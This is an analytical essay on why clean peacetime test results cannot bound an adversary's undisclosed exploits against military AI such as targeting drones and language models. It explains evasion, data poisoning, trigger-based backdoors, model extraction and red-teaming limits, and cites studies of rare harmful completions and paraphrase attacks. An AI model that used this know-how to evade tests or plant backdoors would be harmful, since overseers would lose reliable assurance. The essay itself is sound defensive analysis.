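# Why peacetime testing cannot bound an adversary's undisclosed exploits against military AI

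## What a peacetime test measures and what an undisclosed exploit is

Armed forces test weapons, including those that contain artificial intelligence (AI), before issuing them to troops, and use the results to help decide which weapons to buy and where to use them. A hostile state can study one of these weapons in secret, perhaps from a captured example or a stolen design, find a way to make it fail, and save that discovery for a war.

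An *exploit* is an input, signal, object or intrusion that reliably makes a system fail in a way the attacker wants. An *undisclosed exploit* is one the adversary has and the system's owner does not know about. Owners want tests to *bound* the harm from such exploits, which means setting a justified upper limit on how likely or how damaging a failure can be. Whether tests can do this depends on what they measure.

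### One drone, from the workshop to the front

A hypothetical small attack drone has a camera and a program that picks out military vehicles. This is now an ordinary task for software. The Ukrainian software described in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds.

The program is a *learned system*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Developers feed it labelled pictures of tanks, trucks and tractors, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. A vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and an engineer usually can't learn anything about tanks by looking at one of them. Some of the pictures now come from the battlefield. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'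 to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train targeting drones on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine.

Developmental testing comes first, while engineers can still change the design. They hold back some of the labelled pictures from training, run the trained model on them and count the errors. If the model gets 9,600 out of 10,000 right, 96 per cent is a good estimate of its accuracy on other pictures taken from similar heights in similar weather, of vehicles whose crews did nothing to confuse it.

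It is also an average, and for learned systems an average is a poor guide to the worst case. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why. Testers normally spread their trials across the range of conditions and interpolate between them. This works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can predict from physics where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. In most learned systems, a tiny change of input can flip the output, and no theory predicts where this will happen. The department therefore advises a separate search for "failure modes lurking between the design points", in which testers choose each trial based on the results of the last.

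Next the drone goes to an *operational test*, a trial of the complete system with typical users under realistic conditions, run to inform a fielding decision. Soldiers now launch the drone, the camera shakes, the radio link drops out, and a tired operator misreads the screen. Such a trial catches faults that no set of stored pictures could reveal, but it includes only a limited number of flights. The Department of Defense quotes the Pentagon's AI office as conceding that operational testing cannot feasibly cover all the conditions in which a system may have to work. According to a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the scenarios easily reach "billions to trillions of combinations" once testers combine weather, terrain, background clutter, friendly forces and possible threats.

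Testing should continue after the drone enters service. Dangerous failures are often too rare to show up in a short trial, so the same guidebook recommends monitoring and new attacks by friendly testers after fielding. Each retraining also changes the system that the earlier tests measured.

### Three sources of failure

The fielded drone may miss a tank because of natural variation, such as snow on the hull, dirt on the lens, or light unlike anything in the training pictures. Nobody arranged these conditions to defeat the drone, so testers can sample them, and more flights in more places give a better estimate of how often the drone will miss. Developmental and operational tests are best at this kind of sampling.

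It may also miss the tank because of known enemy action, such as netting, decoys, smoke, or a jammer whose type the owner's intelligence service has identified. Testers check for this with *threat-representative testing*, which uses intelligence to build stand-ins for enemy weapons, jammers and hackers and pits the system against them. They may also use a *red team*, a friendly team that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. When the red team copies a particular adversary's known methods, this is called *adversary emulation*. These methods are only as good as the intelligence behind them. The Department of Defense warns testers that adversary nations conceal their plans and tactics and actively mislead American observers, and it lists assumptions about enemy behaviour among the limitations of adversarial testing.

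Finally, the enemy may do something that nobody on the owner's side has thought of. Suppose an enemy laboratory tries millions of variants on a copy of the model and finds an arrangement of tape and netting on a turret that makes the program report a tractor. The owner's test plan cannot include this arrangement because the owner does not know about it. A red team free to try anything might find it by chance, and the owner could then add it to the list of known threats. Such open-ended searching is the only kind of test that addresses unforeseen enemy action, and it covers no more than the team has the time and imagination to try.

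Natural variation and unforeseen enemy action can produce the same input, but they differ in how often it appears. If the arrangement of tape and netting would occur by accident once in a billion flights, it adds practically nothing to the drone's average error, and a tester concerned only with natural variation is right to ignore it. But an enemy who knows about it can put it on every tank. The drone could then score close to zero on those tanks, even though it would still score 96 per cent on ordinary pictures.

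### How an attacker defeats a learned system

In *evasion*, the attacker changes what the sensor sees so that the trained model gives a wrong answer. The turret is one example. In another, a well-known experiment, researchers altered a stop sign and a classifier reported a speed limit sign. In *data poisoning*, the attacker slips doctored examples into the training data so that the model learns something useful to the attacker. Retraining on battlefield footage gives the enemy a chance to do this, because the enemy controls part of what the cameras film.

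A *planted backdoor* makes the model behave normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular symbol painted on a roof. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, notes that ordinary performance tests can expose crude poisoning that lowers performance below the required level. A backdoor doesn't lower the scores on those tests, and the report calls testing for every possible trigger intractable.

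In *model extraction*, the attacker queries a model many times and trains a substitute on its answers. The substitute does no damage itself, but it lets the attacker look for evasions in private. The last type of attack is *intrusion* into the software around the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes how AI systems depend on specialised programs and large data stores. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) says that an attacker can subvert the learned part by editing a configuration file or tampering with the flow of data. The National Academies committee thought that such conventional threats often outweigh the new ones.

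What an attacker can do depends on *attacker access*, meaning whether they have only the system's outputs, a similar model, or the full design and trained parameters. Much published research assumes unimpeded access to the model, and the committee judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with normal protections. That is a good reason not to assume laboratory success rates will hold on the battlefield. But the committee also noted that attackers can sometimes develop an attack on a model they can reach and use it on one they cannot, and that they can manipulate the scene in front of a sensor without any access to the model. It also warned that an adversary who sees the training and test data, even without altering it, can use it to look for ways to make the system fail after it has passed its tests.

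Defences help less than their test results suggest against an *adaptive attack*, which is designed after the defence is fixed and aimed at that defence. The committee found that existing defences target known attacks and are ineffective against novel ones, and that models often lose performance as they gain robustness.

### Why the flaws are hard to repair

Ordinary software has exploits too, and its owners deal with them by finding and patching the faults. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary software with AI in this respect. A typical coding error is an isolated mistake, such as a failure to check user input. A programmer can find the line, correct it with a small change and rerun the tests.

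When the drone takes a tank for a tractor, there is no such line of code. Millions of parameters acting together produced the answer, and engineers can usually see the input and the output but not why one led to the other. The cause may be a few training examples whose effect appears only in rare situations. Engineers can retrain the model with pictures of the disguised turret, but a slightly different disguise may still fool it. Retraining also changes how the model handles other pictures, so they have to repeat earlier tests. For over a decade, researchers have studied doctored images that fool classifiers, but Sinha and colleagues see little progress on making classifiers robust to them.

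The contrast is one of degree, because some flaws in conventional systems are also hard to fix. The same paper cites Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors that engineers cannot patch in general, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Still, if flaws in learned systems are generally harder to close, an exploit against such a system will tend to stay useful for longer, which makes hoarding it more attractive.

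### What the thesis claims

Testing can find exploits and can estimate performance under specified conditions, but a clean result does not by itself bound what an adversary may have found in secret.

The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on *test sensitivity*, the probability that a test finds an exploit of a given kind if one exists. Testers can measure this for some kinds of exploit. For example, they could plant fifty backdoors in copies of the drone's model, give the copies to a red team that does not know the triggers, and count how many it finds. If it finds forty-eight, its failure to find a backdoor in the real model is some evidence that there is none, at least of the kinds planted. Testers cannot do this for a kind of attack that nobody on the owner's side has imagined, because they have nothing to plant. A clean result then looks the same whether the test's sensitivity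 is high or close to zero. The enemy may also have searched for longer than the testers did, or with better tools.

The words "by itself" allow for bounds from other sources. If the drone's battery lasts for twenty kilometres, no trick played on its recognition program will make it hit something forty kilometres away. That limit on the damage comes from the battery, not from the drone's score on held-back pictures. Designers can also add limits, for example with a simpler and more dependable controller that takes over when a monitor flags the learned one as unreliable, though the monitor then needs testing too.

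Testing is still useful. It is how an owner learns about natural variation, which affects every flight. It also removes weaknesses that an enemy could otherwise have used, and looking harder finds more of them. The Department of Defense describes a case in which specialists examined an uncrewed aircraft under neural-network control after its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before its test flights. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. These were accident hazards found by analysis on paper, so the case does not measure how well testers find hostile exploits. It does show that an extra search can find many serious problems that completed reviews missed.

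The thesis also does not imply that any enemy has a devastating exploit against any particular weapon. Without a bound, the owner does not know how much harm an undisclosed exploit could do, and the actual harm may be small.

### How much now depends on these systems

In March 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS published *Safe and Effective*, which illustrated military AI with reports of basic autonomy in Ukrainian drones and of Israeli targeting in Gaza. Military use of AI has since spread widely. In its 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through a targeting platform called Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used it to draw up and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38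 days. These figures come from press reports and Pentagon data, which don't show how many of the strikes would have gone differently without the model.

Both sides in Ukraine also use AI. *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Russia uses it for target recognition and drone routes, and Ukraine for automated gun turrets. In December, a Ukrainian brigade tested an AI navigation system for ground robots during a combat mission (Militarnyi, *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat*, 2026). According to УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet replace the operator completely.

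The time for testing is getting shorter. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release, and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry add that the number of companies cleared to supply such models to the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May, with no matching growth in the capacity to evaluate them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, expressly excluded generative AI, which includes Claude and its competitors, when it took effect.

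## Statistical theory: what a run of successful trials proves

Suppose testers fly the drone at 300 tanks and it recognises every one. Statisticians have a standard method for turning such a record into an upper limit on how often the drone fails, and the method is sound for failures that arise by chance.

### From a clean record to an upper limit

If every trial has the same probability of failure, p, and no trial affects another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5 per cent, the chance of 300 straight successes would be about one in five million, so the testers can rule that value out. They can't rule out a p of 0.1 per cent, because the chance of the same record would then be 74 per cent.

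By convention, they rule out every p that would have given the clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit is therefore the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on p is about 1 per cent.

The "95 per cent" attached to this limit describes the method. If the drone failed 1 per cent of the time or more, at least 95 in 100 such test programmes would produce at least one failure. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this drone's failure rate is below 1 per cent. That probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the trials.

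Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the requirement for software that acts on demand:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) | Clean trials needed (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

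Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent.

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guide because developers tend to plug their numbers into this formula without checking its conditions. Three hundred flights over one field on one sunny afternoon are not 300 independent trials. Retraining the model halfway through changes p. Someone must also notice every failure, including any tank that the drone flies past without detecting. The record may also depend on a condition that nobody wrote down. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not use GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

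### The cost of very low failure rates

For some systems, a 1 per cent chance of failure is far too high. Airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate similar reliability by testing. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers with one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

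Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting the falling failure rate, and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to under 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

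Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day in service, and testers can feed it ten a second, the same demonstration takes 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls do not work that way. A recognition program is closer to this case, since a computer can run millions of stored pictures through it overnight, although a flight test still takes as long as a flight.

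Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They fitted a statistical model to failures recorded during the testing of a command and control system, whose developers fixed faults as they found them. Some rows of their table:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure | Ratio |
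|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happened because faults that cause frequent failures are caught early, and those that remain are rarer and take longer to find. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

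Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer with no prior opinion, after seeing a system run for a thousand hours without failing, should give it an even chance of lasting another thousand. To expect a million hours without failure after the same test, an observer would have to have more or less believed that before the test began.

None of this rules out a useful upper bound on the failure rate of a cheap attack drone. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than comparable civil ones, because the sophistication that makes them more prone to faults also protects them from the enemy. An army might be happy with a drone that misses one tank in a hundred, and it could afford the 300 flights needed to test for that rate. If the number of trials were the only difficulty, peacetime testing could bound failure rates tightly enough for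 many weapons.

### An enemy who chooses the inputs

The main difficulty is that Littlewood and Strigini require the test cases for all such predictions to be statistically representative of the inputs in operational use. They add that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter and require the test and operational distributions of inputs to be "identical".

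The algebra shows why. Let q(x) be the probability that input x turns up in a trial, and let f(x) be 1 if the drone fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p = the sum of q(x) × f(x) over all inputs x

The failure rate therefore depends on both the drone, through f, and its surroundings, through q. A clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the q that the testers used. An enemy who alters the drone's surroundings replaces q without changing f.

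If one input in a million triggers a flaw, the chance that the flaw appears at least once in 300 random trials is 1 − (0.999999)³⁰⁰, or about 0.03 per cent. The testers will almost certainly see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. They will be right about ordinary encounters, but an attacker who knows the triggering input and can produce it in the field can present it every time, as with the tape and netting.

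More trials help only up to a point. Testers need about three million trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a flaw that one input in a million sets off, and about three billion if only one input in a billion sets it off.

A bound still holds if there is a limit on how far the enemy can shift the odds. Suppose the enemy can make any input at most k times as common as it was in the test. Each term in the sum then grows by a factor of at most k, and the upper limit becomes 3k/n. With 300 clean trials and k = 10, as when an enemy prefers to fight in fog, the limit is 10 per cent, which is still useful. At k = 100 the limit reaches 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. In the one-in-a-million example, k is a million. The owner can't determine k from the test results, and there is no obvious way to estimate it for an exploit the owner has never imagined.

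Ladkin and Littlewood point out that some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which the program stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maintainers know the combination, but a customer may not, and the operating records will usually contain no example of it. If the combination occasionally occurs in the customer's own application, the program will fail each time, despite its excellent record. They add in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the program out of action almost continually, but they don't pursue the security problem because it is outside the scope of a guide to reliability.

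In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) hoped to measure security the way engineers measure reliability, and listed the obstacles. One was that reliability engineers can assume a fixed pattern of use, whereas attackers learn, drop approaches that have failed, and sometimes invent new ones that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the outset.

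One of their examples shows how badly a clean record can mislead. An attacker guesses at random among 1,000 possible passwords, without repeating any, and the first 900 guesses fail. An owner who applied the 3/n rule to those failures would put the chance of a break-in at below 0.33 per cent per guess. The true chance on the next guess is 1 per cent, and the attacker is certain to get in within another hundred guesses. The guesses are not independent, because each failure rules out one password.

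Littlewood and colleagues didn't think these obstacles were necessarily insurmountable. An input invented by an enemy and one that arises naturally look much the same to a system's owner, who foresaw neither. They suggested measuring the attacker's effort instead of time, so that an owner could describe security as the average effort needed for a breach. Effort is a better measure than time for a weapon too. However, their definition of effort includes studying the system off-line or practising on a different one, and the owner sees none of this. The owner and the attacker therefore assign different probabilities to the same event. Ross Anderson, a security researcher, later modelled the two sides as searching for the same flaws.

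### Choosing hard cases on purpose

Testers, like adversaries, can choose their inputs, so they don't have to wait for a one-in-a-million event to occur by chance.

Testers have several ways of doing this. In *stress testing*, they push the system to extremes, such as heavy smoke or a flood of targets. In *combinatorial testing*, they list the conditions that might matter and test every pair of settings, or every triple, together at least once. In *fuzz testing*, a program generates huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and checks for crashes.

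Combinatorial testing can find some flaws in far fewer trials than random testing. Suppose the drone fails when snow on the hull coincides with a certain colour of smoke, and each of these occurs independently in one encounter in a thousand. Random trials will include the pair once in a million trials on average. A combinatorial plan that lists both conditions will include it, perhaps within a few dozen trials. If the drone fails, engineers can deal with the flaw before any enemy uses it. But the plan covers only the conditions on its list.

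*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared hunting for bugs in this way with testing on a realistic sample of inputs. Neither method always left the program more reliable. Bug-hunting can waste effort on failures that almost never occur in use, while realistic sampling tends to find the most frequent failures first. The paper ranked bugs only by how much they add to the overall failure rate. That ranking no longer holds against an attacker, who can make a rare failure common. This is a strong reason to test military systems on hard cases, and a stronger one than exists for a payroll program.

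But the result is no longer a failure rate. If 300 hand-picked hard cases produce no failures, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1 per cent, but that figure would not apply to ordinary encounters or to what the enemy will do, because the cases are not a random sample of either. At best they are a sample of what this team of testers tends to think of. Frankl and colleagues write that methods of this type give no "technically defensible" assessment of the resulting reliability.

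Engineers in other fields can sometimes get round this by overloading a structure. A bridge that carries twice its rated load will carry the rated load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this argument fails for software because it depends on behaviour changing smoothly along a known scale of stress, while programs fail on particular combinations of events. They considered stress testing software "an aid in debugging" much more than a way to measure dependability. The argument fails for learned systems for the same reason.

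Research on fuzzing comes closest to giving a number that applies to an attacker. *STADS* (2018) compares a fuzzer to a naturalist discovering species, where a species might be a path through the program. If the last m inputs have revealed no new species, the chance that the next one will is roughly 1/m. In the paper's example, that chance had fallen to about two in a hundred million after 100 hours. The chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability can be no higher, because a new vulnerability would also count as a new species.

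*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that this estimate covers only the fuzzer that produced it, or an attacker with a similarly powerful one. If a phone app has a flaw that appears only when the battery runs low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the estimate doesn't cover that flaw. The limit also applies per input. Two in a hundred million means one new path in about fifty million further inputs, which is not many for a state with a computing centre and several years.

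### Estimating rare failures of AI models

Developers of language models also care about rare failures, because a model that answers billions of requests will produce one-in-a-million failures every day, and no test set contains that many requests. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways to estimate the rates of such failures from far fewer trials than the 3/n rule requires. These methods matter for armed forces that now use language models to plan strikes.

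A language model normally picks its words at random from a range of likely ones, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each, and complied at least once with 74 per cent when they drew 10,000 answers to each.

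They used *importance sampling* to avoid drawing so many answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, collected its failures, and then corrected for the higher failure rate. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and in general they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting would.

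This method lets testers choose hard cases and still get a failure rate, which hand-picking alone does not allow. It works because they can calculate exactly how much likelier they made each case. A language model makes that calculation possible by assigning a probability to every word it writes, but nobody has such a probability for an arrangement of tape and netting on a turret.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. Their running example is a model given extra training to write secure code for comparing secret passwords. Two thousand runs typically show no failures, but, as they remark, "zero is not a rate". They reversed the effect of the extra training and continued past the original model until insecure code became common. They then measured how fast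 its frequency was changing and extrapolated back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled runs per measurement, 37 of their 41 estimates came within a factor of three of the rates obtained by brute-force counting.

Reichherzer and colleagues also tried reweighting the failures from the same runs, as in importance sampling. For some longer programs, which can go wrong in several ways, the amplified model hardly ever produced the kind of failure that mattered. In one such case reweighting gave about one seventy-fifth of the true rate. Extrapolation did much better there, but in another case it gave one eighth of the true rate. They could tell which failures the amplified runs had missed only because they had already done the brute-force count, which someone using the method in practice would not have. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), which concerns the worst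 runs of AI agents, similarly reports that a short pilot can miss a rare but serious outcome, and that the method then allocates too few trials to looking for it.

Both methods that start from a deliberately worse model need access to the original model's internals or word probabilities, a reliable way to recognise a failure, and a fixed set of requests. An owner can usually arrange the first and often the second, but the fixed set of requests is a problem. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests without trying to defeat any safeguard. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request harmfully, but a 19 per cent chance for a paraphrase of it. If harmless rewording can raise the risk that much, an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what a hostile user could achieve with another.

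Other methods estimate risk across a whole population of inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each of several hundred requests was to produce a dangerous answer, fitted a line through the ten worst, and extended it to predict the worst request in a much larger set. When the method was used to forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for small models that always give the same answer to the same input, which makes them closer to the drone's recognition program. The paper notes that, for the rarest events, methods that search through possible inputs often find no trigger and estimate the probability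 as exactly zero.

All these population estimates refer to a stated distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in testing and in service come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. Parulekar and Liu warn that an adversarial shift can make rare failures much more common. The new methods greatly reduce the number of trials required, which was Butler and Finelli's problem, but using them still requires knowing q.

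Jones and colleagues also considered the alternative of searching directly for inputs that cause failure, as an attacker would. This can find failures too rare to matter in normal use. It can also miss real ones if the searchers look at the wrong part of the system or stop before reaching the worst case.

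## Search models: tester and attacker looking for the same flaws

Testers and attackers search the same stock of flaws, so the testers may find an attacker's flaw first. Ross Anderson estimated how often that would happen in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). His example is ordinary software, but the reasoning applies to anything with a great many flaws that each take a long time to find.

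### Anderson's example and its arithmetic

In Anderson's example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. Brian works for the army and has to find the flaw Paddy would use before Paddy does. The computer runs a large product like Windows 2000, which Anderson supposed had a million bugs, each taking a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the commercial evaluation laboratories, which together give him ten million hours of testing a year.

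To get each side's yearly haul, multiply the hours by the number of bugs and divide by the average time to find one:

- Paddy: 1,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug
- Brian: 10,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 bugs

Brian has 10,000 of the million bugs, so the chance that Paddy's is among them is 1 per cent.

Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs and have a 10 per cent chance of finding the attacker's bug. Those figures don't follow from his assumptions, since Brian would need 100 million hours of testing a year to reach them. Correcting the error strengthens Anderson's point, because a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's hours would then miss the attacker's bug 99 times in 100, rather than 90.

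Anderson added that Brian will find the bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have nine more. That is also too kind to Brian. As the years pass, he increasingly runs into bugs he already knows, so his chance of having a given bug grows more slowly than his hours. If D is the number of hours he has searched and M is the average time to find one bug, the chance is

1 − e^(−D/M)

After ten years, Brian's testing time D is 100 million hours, and he has a 9.5 per cent chance of knowing any given bug. Paddy then has about ten bugs, and Brian doesn't know about nine of them. To have a 63 per cent chance of knowing any given bug, Brian would need a billion hours of testing, which would take a century at his present rate.

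### Several exploits and a stolen design

If the defender has that billion hours, it has a 63 per cent chance of having found any given flaw the attacker holds. An attacker with five independent flaws loses them all only if the defender has found all five, which has a probability of 0.63⁵, or about 10 per cent. The chance that at least one flaw survives is therefore about 90 per cent.

| Flaws the attacker holds | Chance that at least one survives, if the defender finds each with probability 63% | Chance of finding each flaw that the defender needs for a 95% chance of finding them all |
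|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.5% |

The number of flaws an attacker holds depends partly on the attacker's access. In Anderson's model, only Brian has the source code. If Paddy steals it, each hour he spends searching might be worth several without it. If this multiplier, g, is 10, Paddy finds ten bugs a year instead of one. Brian's chance of knowing any one of them is still 1 per cent, because the theft doesn't help his own search. Against the much better defender in the table, an attacker with ten flaws instead of one raises the chance that at least one survives from 37 to 99 per cent.

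With N for the number of flaws and A for the attacker's hours, the average number of flaws that the attacker has and the defender lacks is roughly

g × N × (A/M) × e^(−D/M)

The owner of the attack drone knows D, and the rate at which testers find new flaws gives some evidence about N and M. But the enemy keeps A and g secret. The owner can estimate what proportion of the enemy's exploits testing has removed without knowing how many there were at first. States steal weapon designs, so g may well be large. Experiments that vary attacker access give some idea of its size for learned systems.

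The formula favors defenders in one respect. The attacker's stock grows in proportion to g but shrinks exponentially with the defender's hours. To cancel a tenfold increase in g, the defender needs another 2.3 × M hours, and a hundredfold increase takes 4.6 × M. Brian could do that in a few days if M were 10,000 hours, but with M at a billion hours he has no hope of doing it.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

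Anderson made up his numbers to illustrate the argument. In 2017, two groups measured how often separate parties find the same flaw in real software.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, draws on records of more than 200 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. All were *zero-days*, meaning that they used flaws for which the software's maker had released no fix. Outsiders found and disclosed less than 1 per cent of the group's stock in a typical 90 days, 5.7 per cent in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

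In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used software developers' records of serious flaws to count how many had reports from at least two separate parties. The share was 12.7 per cent across the whole dataset. By product, it was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14 per cent for Firefox, 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system (77 of 352) and two flaws in 57 for OpenSSL, an encryption library.

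The two studies compared different groups of searchers. Herr and colleagues studied people who were all looking for flaws to report, many of them with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart compared one secretive group with the public, and they suggest the overlap was small because private exploit developers look for different flaws and find them in different ways. Automated testing and reading code by hand, for instance, often find different flaws. Their RAND figure is the better guide to undisclosed exploits, but it comes from a single group, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether a state's collection would look similar. Herr and colleagues mention one leak from such a collection, that of the US National Security Agency. Someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and colleagues advise treating this 20 per cent figure sceptically because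 it isn't clear what share of the agency's exploits leaked.

A year of public bug-hunting therefore had a test sensitivity of 5.7 per cent against that private group's exploits. Even the higher estimates are too low to protect the defender. If an attacker has five independent exploits and outsiders find each with the 21.9 per cent probability estimated for Android, the chance that they find all five is 0.219⁵, or about one in 2,000. At the RAND figure of 40 per cent over 14 years, the attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of keeping at least one.

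All these rates come from ordinary software and may not carry over to the patterns of tape and netting that fool a vision model. A red team and an enemy laboratory could run the same attack program on the same model and probably still find different patterns.

### When some flaws are easier to find than others

Anderson assumed that every bug was equally likely to be found. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the million bugs are easy, each taking a million hours to find on average, while each of the rest still takes a billion. In a year, Paddy finds about one easy bug and one hard one. Brian finds nearly all the easy bugs and 1 per cent of the hard ones.

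Brian now knows about half of what Paddy knows, rather than 1 per cent, but he is no more likely than before to find Paddy's hard bug. Once Brian has fixed the easy bugs, Paddy finds one bug a year instead of two, and more years of testing at the same rate will hardly reduce that further. Littlewood and Strigini's failure records showed the same diminishing returns, and Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, cites an earlier paper, co-written by Anderson, that predicts them in any large system.

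The first round of fixes is still well worth making. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws in Chrome and Firefox were to find, and concluded that finding and patching them made vulnerabilities harder for attackers to find.

Because some flaws are harder to find than others, an otherwise useful way to estimate how many are left is also unreliable. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. An owner could do the same with two red teams. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and they have *c* in common, the total number of flaws is about *a* × *b* ÷ *c*.

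In the example with easy and hard bugs, two teams with a million hours each would find about 1,630 bugs apiece, with about 400 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 6,600, but the true number is a million. Because nearly all the shared bugs are easy ones, the estimate leaves out almost all the hard ones, which a patient enemy is likely to end up with.

The tester's and attacker's searches may not be independent, and this can help the defender. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other, according to Herr and colleagues. If testers and attackers also tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, perhaps because a new tool or idea leads both to look in the same place, testers who keep up with the latest techniques will find more of the enemy's exploits than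 Anderson's model predicts. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, although the method somewhat exaggerates this share because people mostly stop reporting a flaw once a fix is public.

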